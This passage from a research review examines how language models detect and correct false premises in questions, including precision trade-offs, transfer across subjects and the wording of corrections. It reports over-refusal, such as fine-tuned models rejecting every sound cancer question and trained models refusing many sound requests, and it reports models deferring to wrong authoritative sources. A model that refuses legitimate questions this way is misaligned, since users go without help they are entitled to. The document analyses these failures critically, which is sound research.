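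Wang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the fine-tuning method from FalseQA on newer data. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions from Cancer-Myth using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The share of false premises that the model fully corrected rose from 1% to 62%, and another 27% of its replies were right apart from minor errors. But the model rejected all 100 sound questions in the test. At a 13% base rate, its total is 1.43, compared with 4.49 for the model before fine-tuning.

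The training data are a likely explanation. Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its sound questions, so the researchers took all their sound training examples from ARC-DA, a set of school science questions. Every cancer question in the training data was therefore faulty, and the model could label each question correctly by recognising its subject, without checking any premise.

This explanation is an inference, since Wang and colleagues didn't train a version with sound cancer questions for comparison, but it fits another of their results. With all the retrieved passages in its prompt, the trained model still rejected every sound question but fully corrected only 7% of the false premises, so its tendency to reject sound questions had little to do with finding actual mistakes.

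The version for CREPE had no such shortcut, because both kinds of question came from the same forum. It flatly rejected only 4% of the sound questions, up from 1% before training, but the share of false premises it fully corrected fell from 20% to 13%. Sound questions from the same source therefore seem to prevent indiscriminate objections, but they don't teach a model which premises are false. CREPE's training set also has almost three sound questions for every faulty one, which may have encouraged the model to answer normally.

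FalseQA is easier in both respects. Its questions with true premises match the faulty ones in style and subject, and its false premises are mostly claims that a model can already identify as absurd. Good results on FalseQA may not carry over to data that lack either feature.

### How many objections would be right?

A person who receives an objection needs to know how likely it is to be correct. This is the precision of the model's challenges, and it depends on the base rate p, the detection rate D and the false-challenge rate F:

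precision = pD / [pD + (1 − p)F]

If 13% of questions have a false premise, then out of 1,000 questions, 130 have one and 870 don't. The table applies these counts to results from Hu and colleagues and from Wagner. The first two rows differ only in which questions without false premises were used to measure the false-challenge rate.

| Method | D | F | Right objections per 1,000 questions | Wrong objections | Precision |
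|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACAW with replay, measured on near twins | 85.6% | 12.2% | 111 | 106 | 51% |
| MACAW with replay, measured on school science | 85.6% | 1.4% | 111 | 12 | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to look for false assumptions every time | 74% | 57% | 96 | 496 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told only when a probe is suspicious | 42% | 14% | 55 | 122 | 31% |

On near twins, about half of MACAW's objections would be wrong, even though it makes relatively few errors on either kind of question. Real questions are probably less tricky than the twins and more varied than school science, so its precision in use might be between 51% and 90%. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is uncertain. With the twins' false-challenge rate, precision would be 38% if the base rate were 8%, and 65% if it were 21%.

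Telling Llama to look for false assumptions in every question produces about five wrong objections for each right one. The same instruction gives Qwen2.5 7B a precision of 13%, the same as objecting at random. The probe raises Qwen's precision to 28%. Even with the probe, most of both models' objections would be wrong.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Any one way of judging premises involves an unavoidable trade-off between catching false premises and wrongly challenging true ones. Suppose a model gives every question a suspicion score and objects when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add objections, so catching more false premises this way risks more false challenges. A better checker separates questions with false premises more widely from those with true ones, so it can catch more false premises at the same false-challenge rate.

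Gemini's results on Cancer-Myth look mostly like a change of threshold. Suppose a score of 4 or 5 on a false-premise question counts as a detection, and a score of 1 or 2 on a sound question as a false challenge. Four of the methods then line up as follows:

| Method | Detection rate | False-challenge rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answering | 29% | 0% |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 50% | 3% |
| PreWoMe | 88% | 38% |
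| Prompt tuned on false premises only | 97% | 75% |

Each further gain in detection brings more false challenges than the last, as one would expect if the model's threshold for challenging a question fell while its ability to tell false premises from sound ones stayed the same. The other four methods did worse. The dual-critique prompt, for example, detected 54% of the false premises while challenging 27% of the sound questions.

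The tuning data evidently affect how readily a model challenges premises. Including questions with true premises reduced false challenges from 75% to 3%, but it also reduced detection of false premises from 97% to 50%. Balanced data can therefore prevent the worst over-flagging, but they don't make the model much better at telling true premises from false ones.

Better information sometimes helps a model correct more false premises without rejecting more true ones. On Syn-QA², web search raised the share of false premises that Gemini fully corrected from 76% to 89%, while the share of sound questions it flatly rejected stayed at 8%. Web search didn't help at all on Cancer-Myth and CREPE. The probe also improved selectivity, by giving the models a signal they weren't using in their replies.

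Wang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to checkers that reject premises they can't confirm. Yu and colleagues suggest that confirming a true premise takes a much more exhaustive search than noticing a false one, because most texts don't state outright whether a question's premise is correct.

Comparisons between models also suggest that a model can detect false premises well without often challenging true ones. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) tests models in conversations about pictures that begin with up to three turns without false premises. On average, the models wrongly corrected the user in only 1.0% to 1.3% of those turns, but they differed substantially in how often they corrected false premises later. RPCBench found a similarly low rate of false challenges. Because *FPCO-Dialog* puts the turns without false premises first, it doesn't test whether a model that has just corrected several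 mistakes becomes too suspicious of the next question.

### When is a wrong objection worth the risk?

The weighted score gives equal weight to a point lost on a false-premise question and a point lost on a sound one. That may be wrong in medicine, because Zhu and colleagues warn that patients whose misconceptions go uncorrected may delay or forgo effective treatment. This could happen to the woman with advanced lymphoma whose family believes nothing can be done.

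If 13% of questions have false premises, the prompt tuned only on false premises beats plain answering when each point on a false-premise question is worth more than six points on a sound one (0.87 × 2.44 / (0.13 × 2.71) = 6.0). To beat the prompt tuned on both kinds of question, each point on a false-premise question would have to be worth more than eight points on a sound one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that false premises may be more common in medicine and law than in WildChat, which would lower both thresholds.

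A system could also decide case by case. Let π be the probability that a particular premise is false, M the harm of missing it if it is false and W the harm of wrongly rejecting it if it is true. Staying silent costs πM on average, and objecting costs (1 − π)W, so the system should object when

π > W / (W + M)

The threshold is 50% if a miss is as bad as a wrong objection, and 10% if a miss is nine times as bad. A model would then object more readily when someone assumes that a cancer is untreatable than when someone assumes that a hepatitis B vaccination will help an uncle recover from liver cancer. But the rule requires a reasonably accurate π, and the checkers tested so far don't provide one. The models tested by Zhu and colleagues also did worst on premises that no treatment is available or that a side effect is inevitable, and the first kind is among the most dangerous to miss.

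Some medical premises deserve a challenge even if they aren't false. *MedRedFlag* (2026) describes a prompt for extracting the "false or unsafe" assumptions that a physician's reply rejects, corrects or replaces. A test that labels premises only as true or false would count challenging a true but unsafe assumption as an error.

Rejecting a true premise can do harm in medicine too. One of the Cancer-Myth questions with true premises mentions an oncologist's advice to end a pregnancy, and a model that called this a misconception would contradict the patient's doctor.

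## Does the skill carry over to new subjects and new kinds of premise?

The skill carries over at least in part, but most of the experiments don't show whether a model has learned to recognise new false premises or has become readier to refuse. After Shi and colleagues trained four models on unanswerable mathematics, three of them declined 70% to 99% of unanswerable factual questions, but the researchers did not test whether the models also declined answerable ones. Wagner got a more modest result from a better-controlled experiment. Probes trained on SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions are mostly philosophical or speculative, detected false premises in Reddit questions with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.70, nearly as well as similar probes trained on Reddit questions.

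A model that handles one kind of change from its training questions may not handle another. Suppose a developer trains a model on questions that give the wrong date for a film. People may then ask it about cancer drugs, which is a new subject, or about a film that doesn't exist, which is a new kind of premise. They may also give it a problem with a number missing, or ask for an essay instead of an answer. In RPCBench, for example, the same models caught 63% of contradictory requests but only 10% of requests with missing information.

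The main experiments changed different things:

| Trained or fitted on | Tested on | New kind of fault? | Sound items in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable mathematics | Unanswerable factual questions (SelfAware) | Yes | None on factual subjects |
| Wrong details about prizes | Wrong details about films | No | None |
| Requests that treat one drug as two | The same mistake about performers, writers and places | No | 20 assorted requests |
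| SelfAware | False premises on Reddit (CREPE) | Yes | Yes, from the same forum |
| Passages that lack the answer | False premises on Reddit (CREPE) | Yes | Yes, from the same forum |

### From mathematics to facts

The SUM models trained only on mathematics problems, a tenth of which had been made unanswerable. SelfAware's unanswerable questions are quite different, such as one that asks where all aliens are located. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions each model declined, first after training that rewarded only right answers and then after training with the unanswerable problems mixed in.

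| Model | Unanswerable mathematics (SUM) | Unanswerable factual questions (SelfAware) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 → 73 | 1 → 94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 2 → 90 | 9 → 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 → 75 | 1 → 70 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0 → 1 | 16 → 35 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about their own uncertainty and the limits of their knowledge. They may be right, but they tested the models only on SelfAware's 1,032 unanswerable questions, not its answerable ones. A model that said "I don't know" to everything outside mathematics would have scored 100%. The study's controls are all mathematics or science problems, so they show only that the models still solved those.

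Two details in the table suggest that general refusal played a part. Both 7-billion-parameter Qwen models declined more often on the unfamiliar subject than on the one they had trained on. The smallest model declined only 1% of the unanswerable mathematics questions, so it had almost no skill to carry over, yet its refusals on SelfAware more than doubled. However, SelfAware's unanswerable questions may be easier to recognise, since Wagner could identify them fairly well from their vocabulary alone.

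Running the same models on SelfAware's answerable questions would help, but the results would be hard to interpret. The five models Wagner tested answered only 28% to 42% of those questions correctly. A model that declines when it lacks the answer should therefore decline many of them, and "I don't know" doesn't show whether it treated the question as unanswerable or just couldn't recall the answer. A fairer control would use only questions that the model answered correctly before training.

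We would learn little about false premises even from a good result on that control. A useful reply to "Where are all aliens located?" would point out that nobody has found any.

### The same mistake in a new subject

In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen and colleagues tested whether training on one subject works on others. Their requests treat two names for one drug as two different drugs, as in "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol", where Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen. To get good refusals, they added two hints to the prompt, one allowing the model to refuse and one reminding it to recall how the names are related. They then trained the models to give the same refusals without the hints.

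The training set had 300 of these requests, all about general drugs. The tests used cancer drugs, performers, writers with pen names, and places with more than one name. These are the results for 100 requests about cancer drugs:

| Model | Refused | Refused with the right reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, untrained | 12% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini, trained | 100% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 30% | 0% |
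| Llama 3 8B, trained | 99% | 70% |

Chen and colleagues report similar results for the other three subjects. The right-hand column is the better evidence of transfer, because a model could refuse everything without explaining why. However, the right reason in every training example was that the two names mean the same thing, so a model could learn to say that about any two names. Requests about things that differ, such as "Tell me why acetaminophen is gentler on the stomach than ibuprofen", would test for this.

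After training, GPT-4o mini also refused 5 of 20 sound requests and Llama refused 8 of 20. Those rates are high, although Chen and colleagues say that the training did not lead to over-rejection, since the models largely complied and gave reasonable explanations when they didn't. With so few requests, the true refusal rates could be from about 9% to 49% for GPT-4o mini and from 19% to 64% for Llama. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, but those consist mostly of exam questions, which give a model little reason to refuse.

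A likely cause is that the training set contained no sound requests. Sound examples from another subject may not be enough either. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on faulty questions about cancer and sound questions about school science, and the model then rejected every sound question about cancer.

Silencing attention heads also works across subjects, at least within one model. Yuan and colleagues located heads in Llama-2 7B using questions about prizes, then silenced them while the model answered questions about films. Accuracy was about 77% with each of the four prize wordings used to locate heads, compared with 78% for heads located with film questions and 46% for random heads. One prize wording gave the same scores as one film wording on all four versions of the test, so both probably led to the same five heads.

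In the 13-billion-parameter model, the results depended heavily on the wording. Heads located with three of the prize wordings averaged 38%, 40% and 43% accuracy on films, and heads located with the fourth averaged 63%, compared with 24% for random heads. Heads from the second prize wording scored 79% and 77% on two of the film wordings but only 3% and 2% on the other two, no better than random heads. Wording also mattered within a single subject. Heads from the second film wording did well on the first two film wordings but scored only 12% and 10% on the others. In this model, changing the wording could therefore reduce accuracy as much as changing the subject.

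Both sets of questions contain the same kind of mistake, a true fact with one item swapped, and neither includes questions with true premises. The result therefore shows that the heads matter across different subjects, but it doesn't show whether they matter for other kinds of premise.

### A failed transfer that changed too much at once

Wang and colleagues tried the published film heads on Cancer-Myth and found almost no benefit. The share of false premises fully corrected went from 1% to 0% in Qwen2.5 7B, from 3% to 2% in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, and from 6% to 7% in OLMo 3 7B.

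The change of model, rather than the change of subject from films to cancer, may explain this failure, because the heads came from Llama-2 and none of these four models is a Llama-2 model. Wang and colleagues reused the heads because they had worked across tasks, but that finding covered only tasks within one model. Qwen2.5 7B even has a different layout from Llama-2 7B, with 28 layers of 28 heads instead of 32 layers of 32.

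Yuan and colleagues used only facts that the model had recalled correctly when asked, whereas small models may not know the relevant facts about cancer. Many cancer myths, such as the belief that a disease is untreatable, also have no single wrong name or date to target.

A fair test would locate the heads separately in each model, using film facts the model knows, and then try them on cancer facts it also knows. Until someone runs this test, the result is a good reason not to copy head positions between models, but only weak evidence about whether the method works in new subjects.

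### Which kinds of premise are harder?

FalseQA sorts its false premises into eight types, so it can show which ones a trained model finds difficult.

| Type of error | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Property | 23.2% | How long has the Sun been transparent? |
| Action | 19.7% | How far can a fish walk on the street? |
| Scope | 19.6% | Which villain fought Harry Potter in *A Song of Ice and Fire*? |
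| Entity | 11.3% | What is the most common colour of human wings? |
| Event | 8.3% | When did Zuckerberg start Google? |
| Logic | 6.7% | How do you sit down while walking? |
| Causality | 5.6% | Why does drinking more water make you thirstier? |
| Index | 4.6% | What is the 50th largest province in China? |

Hu and colleagues found that the difficulty of detecting each type of error varied between models, but index errors were generally hard to detect and errors of logic and causality were generally easy. Questions that offered a choice were also harder than those that asked for a fact, perhaps because offering two wrong options makes the model more likely to pick one.

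A model can catch many logical errors, such as someone sitting down while walking, by comparing the parts of the question. To reject the question about China's 50th province, it has to know roughly how many provinces China has. Causality errors were nearly as rare in the dataset as index errors but were among the easiest, so rarity probably isn't the main reason index errors are harder. These differences are uncertain, though, because if the test questions had the same mix of types as the dataset, only about 32 contained an index error. With that few questions, a score near 80% has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points.

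These results show which types are difficult, but not whether the skill carries over between types, because the models had trained on all eight. A developer could check this with the same dataset by training on seven types and testing on all the pairs of the eighth. Even the rarest type, index errors, has about 109 pairs, which is enough for such a test.

### From unanswerable questions to false premises

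Wagner's probes provide the clearest evidence on whether the skill carries over to new kinds of fault. The table gives the AUROC of logistic probes for each combination of training and test question sets.

| Model | SelfAware to SelfAware | CREPE to CREPE | SelfAware to CREPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
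| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The probes trained on SelfAware do much worse on CREPE, mostly because CREPE is harder. Even probes trained on CREPE itself reach an AUROC of only 0.69 to 0.73. Training on SelfAware instead lowers the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.06, or by 0.07 to 0.11 compared with the best probes trained on CREPE, which used differences between average activations. Since CREPE's false and sound questions come from the same forum, a general tendency to call questions unanswerable wouldn't raise the AUROC. The activations therefore contain a weak signal common to speculative questions and false premises.

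Another of Wagner's tests used ordinary questions about real and invented countries, which share no vocabulary with SelfAware's unanswerable questions. A probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.76 on the country questions, and one trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. The lower score may be due to how narrow the country questions are. Wagner ran this test on only one small model, Gemma 2 2B.

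Lavi and colleagues instead fitted directions to questions whose accompanying passages might lack the answer. Their scores on CREPE were poor until they reset the threshold using CREPE questions. They had a smaller version of this problem among their own four datasets, where each direction consistently separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones but the best threshold varied. A developer moving a detector to a new subject will therefore probably need some labelled questions from that subject, at least to set the threshold.

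In that study, the simple direction beat a trained classifier by 1.8% to 11.9% on average on unseen single-step datasets. But the classifier did better by 8.4% to 12.2% on MuSiQue, which combines simple questions into ones that take several steps of reasoning. Those questions lack information rather than contain false premises, so this is only indirect evidence. MultiHoax tests multi-step false premises but has no sound controls, so it could not show on its own that training on single-step premises helps.

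### From questions to other requests

A model may correct a false premise in a question but accept the same premise in a task, as GPT-5.1 did in *Knowing but Not Correcting*. Training on questions alone could plausibly leave this weakness in place. The drug experiment doesn't test this, because both its training examples and its tests were requests.

*Authority Bias in Language Models* describes a pattern in the activations that makes models follow wrong answers attributed to a verified source. The researchers found the pattern using trivia questions, then removed the same pattern, without refitting it, as models answered questions from PIQA, a test of common sense about everyday physical tasks. Removing it reduced agreement with wrong sources on both trivia and PIQA in four of the five model families tested. Adding the pattern made two models give in more often in long conversations, but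 the effect in two others was too small to be sure of.

The pattern therefore carried over to a new subject. It carried over less well from sources to users, both in Qwen3.5 and in two other model families. In GPT-OSS, removing a pattern for trusting sources made the model slightly more likely to agree with a wrong user. A model trained to challenge users' premises may therefore still accept a false premise from a web page or another program, so developers should test premises from users and from other sources separately.

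### What a clean test needs

A clean test would change the subject and the kind of premise separately as well as together, and pair every false premise with a true one in nearly the same words. Suppose the training data contain only wrong dates for films, with the right dates as controls. The test could then have four parts:

| Part of the test | False premise | True twin |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, same kind | Who directed *Jaws*, released in 1985? | Who directed *Jaws*, released in 1975? |
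| New subject, same kind | Why did the Berlin Wall fall in 1979? | Why did the Berlin Wall fall in 1989? |
| Same subject, new kind | Who directed the sequel to *Citizen Kane*? | Who directed the sequel to *The Godfather*? |
| New subject, new kind | How does Earth's distance from the Sun cause the seasons? | How does Earth's tilt cause the seasons? |

If the model improved in the second part but not the third, it would have learned to check dates in general. The opposite result would suggest that it had learned to be careful about films. Similar pairs could test whether the skill carries over from questions to essays, or from premises stated by a user to premises in a retrieved document.

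The detection rate alone can make a failure look like a success. Let J be the detection rate minus the false-challenge rate. The share of the improvement that carries over is then

transfer = (gain in J on the new questions) / (gain in J on the familiar questions)

Suppose a model initially challenges 20% of false premises and no true ones, on both familiar and new questions. After training, it challenges 90% of false premises and 10% of true ones on familiar questions, so J rises from 20 to 80 points. On new questions, it challenges 95% of false premises and 70% of true ones, so J rises only from 20 to 25. Detection improved slightly more on new questions than on familiar ones, but the transfer is only 5/60, or about 8%.

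Researchers should also first ask the model about each fact directly, in several wordings, to establish which facts it knows. Otherwise a model that has learned to check premises could fail only because it doesn't know when the Berlin Wall fell. As a control, they should train a second model on the same questions with the replies shuffled. With 200 pairs in each part, the margin of error on J would be about eight points either way, so the test could detect a large failure to transfer but not a small one.

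## What should a correction say so that the person still gets help?

A good correction denies the false premise outright, says what is true instead, and then helps with what the person probably wanted to know. Kaplan argued for denying the premise in 1978, using the question "Which departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners?", asked where no department sells knives. "None" is correct, but it lets the person go on believing that some departments sell knives. "No departments sell knives" corrects that belief and also answers the question.

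### Why "none" misleads

Kaplan argues from the convention that people ask a question only if they think it has more than one possible answer. Anyone who knew that no department sold knives would already know the answer was "none". Asking therefore reveals a belief that some department sells knives, and a reply that doesn't correct this belief implicitly confirms it.

"None" is a good enough answer to the question about the sun's eyes because it also denies the premise. It isn't good enough for the question about knives, because it would also be the right answer if several departments sold knives and none of them sold sharpeners.

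A program that gives only direct answers can leave people to find their own mistakes. Kaplan imagines someone asking a university database which students failed a certain course in spring 1977 and getting an empty list. The person asks whether anyone failed, and the answer is no. They ask how many passed, and the answer is zero. They learn that the course didn't take place only when their fourth question asks whether it did.

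Kaplan's program, CO-OP, treated a query as a set of linked groups. For example, "Which students got Fs in linguistics courses?" links students, Fs, courses and linguistics. If the search found nothing, CO-OP searched for each smaller connected part, such as "linguistics courses", and reported the smallest part that had no matches: "I don't know of any linguistics courses." It ran these checks only after an empty result, because if a query returned names, the things it mentioned had to exist in the database. A language model lacks this safeguard because it can produce an answer to almost any question, including one with a false premise.

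CO-OP could also offer an alternative. When a user asked what NASA Headquarters sponsored in numerical methods, it replied that it had no record of anything, then offered a list of everything NASA Headquarters sponsored. It did not correct harmless mistakes. When a user asked for "the contact" at NASA Headquarters, it gave several names without pointing out that the question assumed only one.

### Which reply people preferred

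Kim and colleagues tested whether people like being told which assumption failed. They compared four replies to each of 100 questions, such as where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel. The first stated only that the question was unanswerable. The second added the reason, that the system could not verify that anyone sells these squirrels. The third gave an irrelevant reason, a random sentence from a related Wikipedia article, in this case about how long the squirrel grows. The fourth was a sentence found by a search program, in this case about a gnome whose owner had decided not to sell it on eBay.

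Five people on Google's internal crowdsourcing platform each made 600 comparisons, covering every pair of replies to every question. For each pair, they could choose one reply or mark both as good or both as bad. They preferred the reply that named the assumption to each of the other three, and the preference over the bare "unanswerable" was especially clear.

The irrelevant reason did check that people didn't simply like longer replies. But an absurd reason is easy to reject, so the comparison doesn't show how naming the assumption would fare against a sensible reply of the same length. The researchers also wrote the winning replies by hand, and none of the four went on to help with what the person might have wanted. The study is good evidence for naming the premise instead of just refusing, but it didn't test what should come next.

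The evidence that people want the extra help is weaker. In an experiment from *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), people preferred replies from a model instructed to attend to what the user implied. But the researchers picked the pairs of replies after seeing the results of an earlier experiment, so the finding doesn't show how often people would prefer such replies in general.

### One question, four replies

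Yu and colleagues' instructions to annotators include a question about why doctors advise against drinking alcohol with antibiotics like clarithromycin. An invented variant is "I've just finished a course of clarithromycin. How long do I have to wait before I can drink alcohol?" This assumes that the person has to wait.

| Kind of reply | Text |
|---|---|
| Accommodating | Wait at least 48 hours after your last tablet. |
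| Refusing | I can't answer that question. |
| Correcting only | You don't have to wait. Clarithromycin isn't one of the antibiotics that react badly with alcohol. |
| Correcting and helping | You don't have to wait. Clarithromycin isn't one of the antibiotics that react badly with alcohol. You may be thinking of metronidazole or tinidazole. With those, people should avoid alcohol until two or three days after the last dose. Check the name on the packet, and ask a pharmacist if you take other medicines. |

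The accommodating reply applies the rule for a different drug. Here the only harm is that the person goes without wine for a couple of days, but a model that accommodated the opposite mistake, that metronidazole and alcohol mix safely, could make someone ill. The person learns nothing from the refusal. The third reply is enough for someone who has the right name for the drug. The fourth also protects someone who has mixed up two drugs, and it explains where the idea of waiting probably came from, which may prevent the same mistake with the next prescription.

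Research on practical tasks gives some support for addressing the underlying belief. In *Fix the Mind, Not the Move*, Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that infers the misconception behind a person's actions and corrects that instead of flagging each wrong move. It corrected 90% of the misconceptions in a user study. A single question gives a model much less evidence than a series of actions does, so the model will sometimes infer the wrong misconception. "You may be thinking of" is therefore safer than "you are confusing this with". If the model can't tell what the person wanted, it can ask, which is also the reply with the highest reward in Tong and colleagues' scheme.

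### Writing the premise and the correction

CREPE includes a writing task that covers the first two parts of a good reply. The model receives a question known to have a false premise and must state the premise, then correct it. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned small T5 models for this. In one version, separate models wrote the premise and the correction. In the other, a single model learned to write both. To train it, they turned each premise in the training data into a correction by adding "It is not the case that" to the front. Each version used either the Reddit comment that exposed the mistake or retrieved Wikipedia passages.

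Two students rated the results for 200 questions on a scale from 0 to 3. For corrections, 0 means wrong or made up, 1 means right but only a denial, 2 means right but lacking detail, and 3 means right and well justified. Consistency measures whether the correction contradicts the stated premise.

| Writer | Premise | Correction | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (reference answers) | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
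| Two models, with the comment | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| One model, with the comment | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Two models, with Wikipedia passages | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| One model, with Wikipedia passages | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.8 |

The models usually named something that the question did assume, but about half of the time that assumption was true. If a model then denies the assumption, its correction is consistent but wrong. The single model did this often because it had learned to start with "It is not the case that". For a question about 150-year prison sentences, it wrote that it is not the case that criminals sentenced to life in prison should be sentenced to life in prison.

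Only the pair of models that could read the comment wrote reasonable corrections, and the comment already contained the correction. These models are far weaker than current ones, so their scores matter less today than what the results show about grading. When both systems used Wikipedia, the single model scored higher than the pair on an automatic measure of word overlap with the reference corrections (28.4 against 24.9), although the students rated the two systems' corrections equally poor. The students agreed with each other in only 63% of their comparisons of corrections.

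### Offering something that exists

When a request doesn't match a picture, a model can offer the closest alternative that does. In *See, Say, and Segment*, Wu, Biamby and colleagues (2023) trained a model called SESAME to mark the object a user describes in a photograph or, if the object isn't there, to say so and, where possible, suggest one that is. Asked for a basketball player in a picture of a tennis match, SESAME replied that there was no basketball player but there was a tennis player. LISA, an earlier model, always marked something in the picture, even when the requested object was missing.

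GPT-3.5 generated the training data by changing one detail in a true description, such as turning "a cat on the chair" into "a cat below the chair". Each false description therefore had a true counterpart that SESAME could learn to suggest as a correction. On one of the three test sets, SESAME rejected 67.9% of the false descriptions and only 3.4% of the true ones.

GPT-4 compared SESAME's suggestions with true descriptions of the object that each false description was based on, and the similarity score was 0.67. The paper's abstract reports this as feedback "judged helpful up to 67% of the time". The score shows that SESAME often suggests the intended object, but no users judged whether the suggestions were helpful.

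A model trained to always offer an alternative can invent one. Wu and colleagues trained one version of their model only on examples that included a suggested correction. It correctly reported that a picture contained no left bookshelf, but then suggested a right bookshelf, which didn't exist either. Many of the false descriptions in the training data had been made by swapping "left" and "right", so the model had learned to swap them back regardless of what the picture showed. Wu and colleagues fixed this by adding examples in which the correct reply is only that the object isn't there. Similar examples would make sense for text, where some false premises have no close alternative that is both true and useful.

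### How often to repeat a correction

*FPCO-Dialog* tests what models do when someone keeps making the same mistake. Each of its 1,080 conversations is about one picture. After three correct questions, the user asks seven that repeat the same wrong description, such as calling a train a bus. Two models judge whether each reply corrects the description, explicitly or just by using the right word.

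A model can answer the question without correcting the description, which the paper calls cooperation. It can also correct the description and still answer. When a user called a pickup truck a sedan and asked which way it was facing, one model said it was a pickup and that it was facing left.

Averaged over 20 models, replies corrected about 56% of wrong identities, 41% of wrong attributes such as colour, and 15% of wrong locations. The gap between identities and attributes depends on which words the researchers swapped, but the low figure for locations depends less on that choice. Ignoring a wrong location is often harmless. If a picture has one grey bicycle and the user mistakenly places it on the right, a question about its handlebars still has a clear answer. The benchmark therefore doesn't count answering without correcting the mistake as an error, and its score doesn't measure whether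 the answers are correct or helpful.

Some models corrected the user noticeably less often after the first wrong question. This could mean they had accepted the mistake, but it could also be reasonable, since seven explicit corrections in a row would be tiresome. A sensible policy is to correct the mistake explicitly once and then keep using the right word. The benchmark gives full credit for this.

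### How people take refusals

No recent study seems to have tested how people react when an assistant corrects a false premise. The closest, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), looked at refusals. It had 599 people each rate their satisfaction with replies to 18 questions, on a scale from 1 to 5. They were most satisfied with right answers and least satisfied with refusals. Wrong answers fell in between, even though people rated them as less accurate than right ones.

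A refusal with no explanation scored about 1.2. Adding a short reason raised the score to 1.9 when two of the 18 replies were refusals, but only to 1.4 when four were, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. The reasons were that the system had found too little information or conflicting information, so they told the person nothing about the subject. A correction does, so people might rate it higher, but the study can't confirm this. The result is more clearly a warning about training models to say "I don't know". If the raters who supply preference data also dislike refusals, they will prefer answers that go along with the false premise.

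Published guidelines also favour correcting a false premise over refusing to answer or answering as if it were true. The first principle in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, is to maximise helpfulness and freedom for users. In its summary, OpenAI adds that models should help people make their own best decisions without steering them. According to a report on the site techyes, this includes politely correcting someone whose question contains a false statement.

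### A right objection with a wrong fact

A reply can object to the false premise but replace it with another falsehood. Yu and colleagues gave a 2022 version of GPT-3 the CREPE question about equal and opposite reactions. None of its six replies explained that the two forces act on different objects, and the researchers marked five as containing false statements. One reply said that the reaction comes slightly later than the action, and another said that it can be weaker. Both replies give the person a reason to doubt the conclusion, but also a new misunderstanding of physics.

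People make this mistake too. According to the comment on the alcohol question in the annotators' instructions, "certain antibiotics, like metronidazole" cause a reaction, but in the sample correction beneath it, antibiotics other than metronidazole generally don't. The correction treats one example as a complete list, which could mislead someone taking tinidazole.

Many graders would miss a correction that is itself wrong. *Authority Bias in Language Models* gives its judge the correct information, but instructs it to check only whether the reply identifies and addresses the false premise. If a question assumed that the *Titanic* was built in Southampton, a reply that it was built in Liverpool could pass, although the ship was built in Belfast. Wagner used a stricter check that compared replies with reference corrections, and only about half of Llama's explicit denials passed.

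Suppose a model has a detection rate of 80%, meaning it challenges 80% of false premises, and it always offers a replacement fact, which is right three times in four. Only 60% of the people who ask a question with a false premise then receive a true correction, and 20% receive a new falsehood.

Users don't reliably notice when an assistant is wrong. In experiments from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who received no feedback were less persuaded by an assistant's false claims than by true ones. But by the end, they trusted an assistant that had misled them as much as others trusted a helpful one. A false correction may be even harder to spot, because the person has just learned that their own belief was wrong.

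Graders should therefore score the denial of the false premise separately from the fact offered to replace it. The CREPE scale already gives a bare denial 1 point and an invented correction 0, and a model can use the same ranking. If it is sure that clarithromycin doesn't react badly with alcohol but unsure which antibiotics do, it should state only the fact about clarithromycin.
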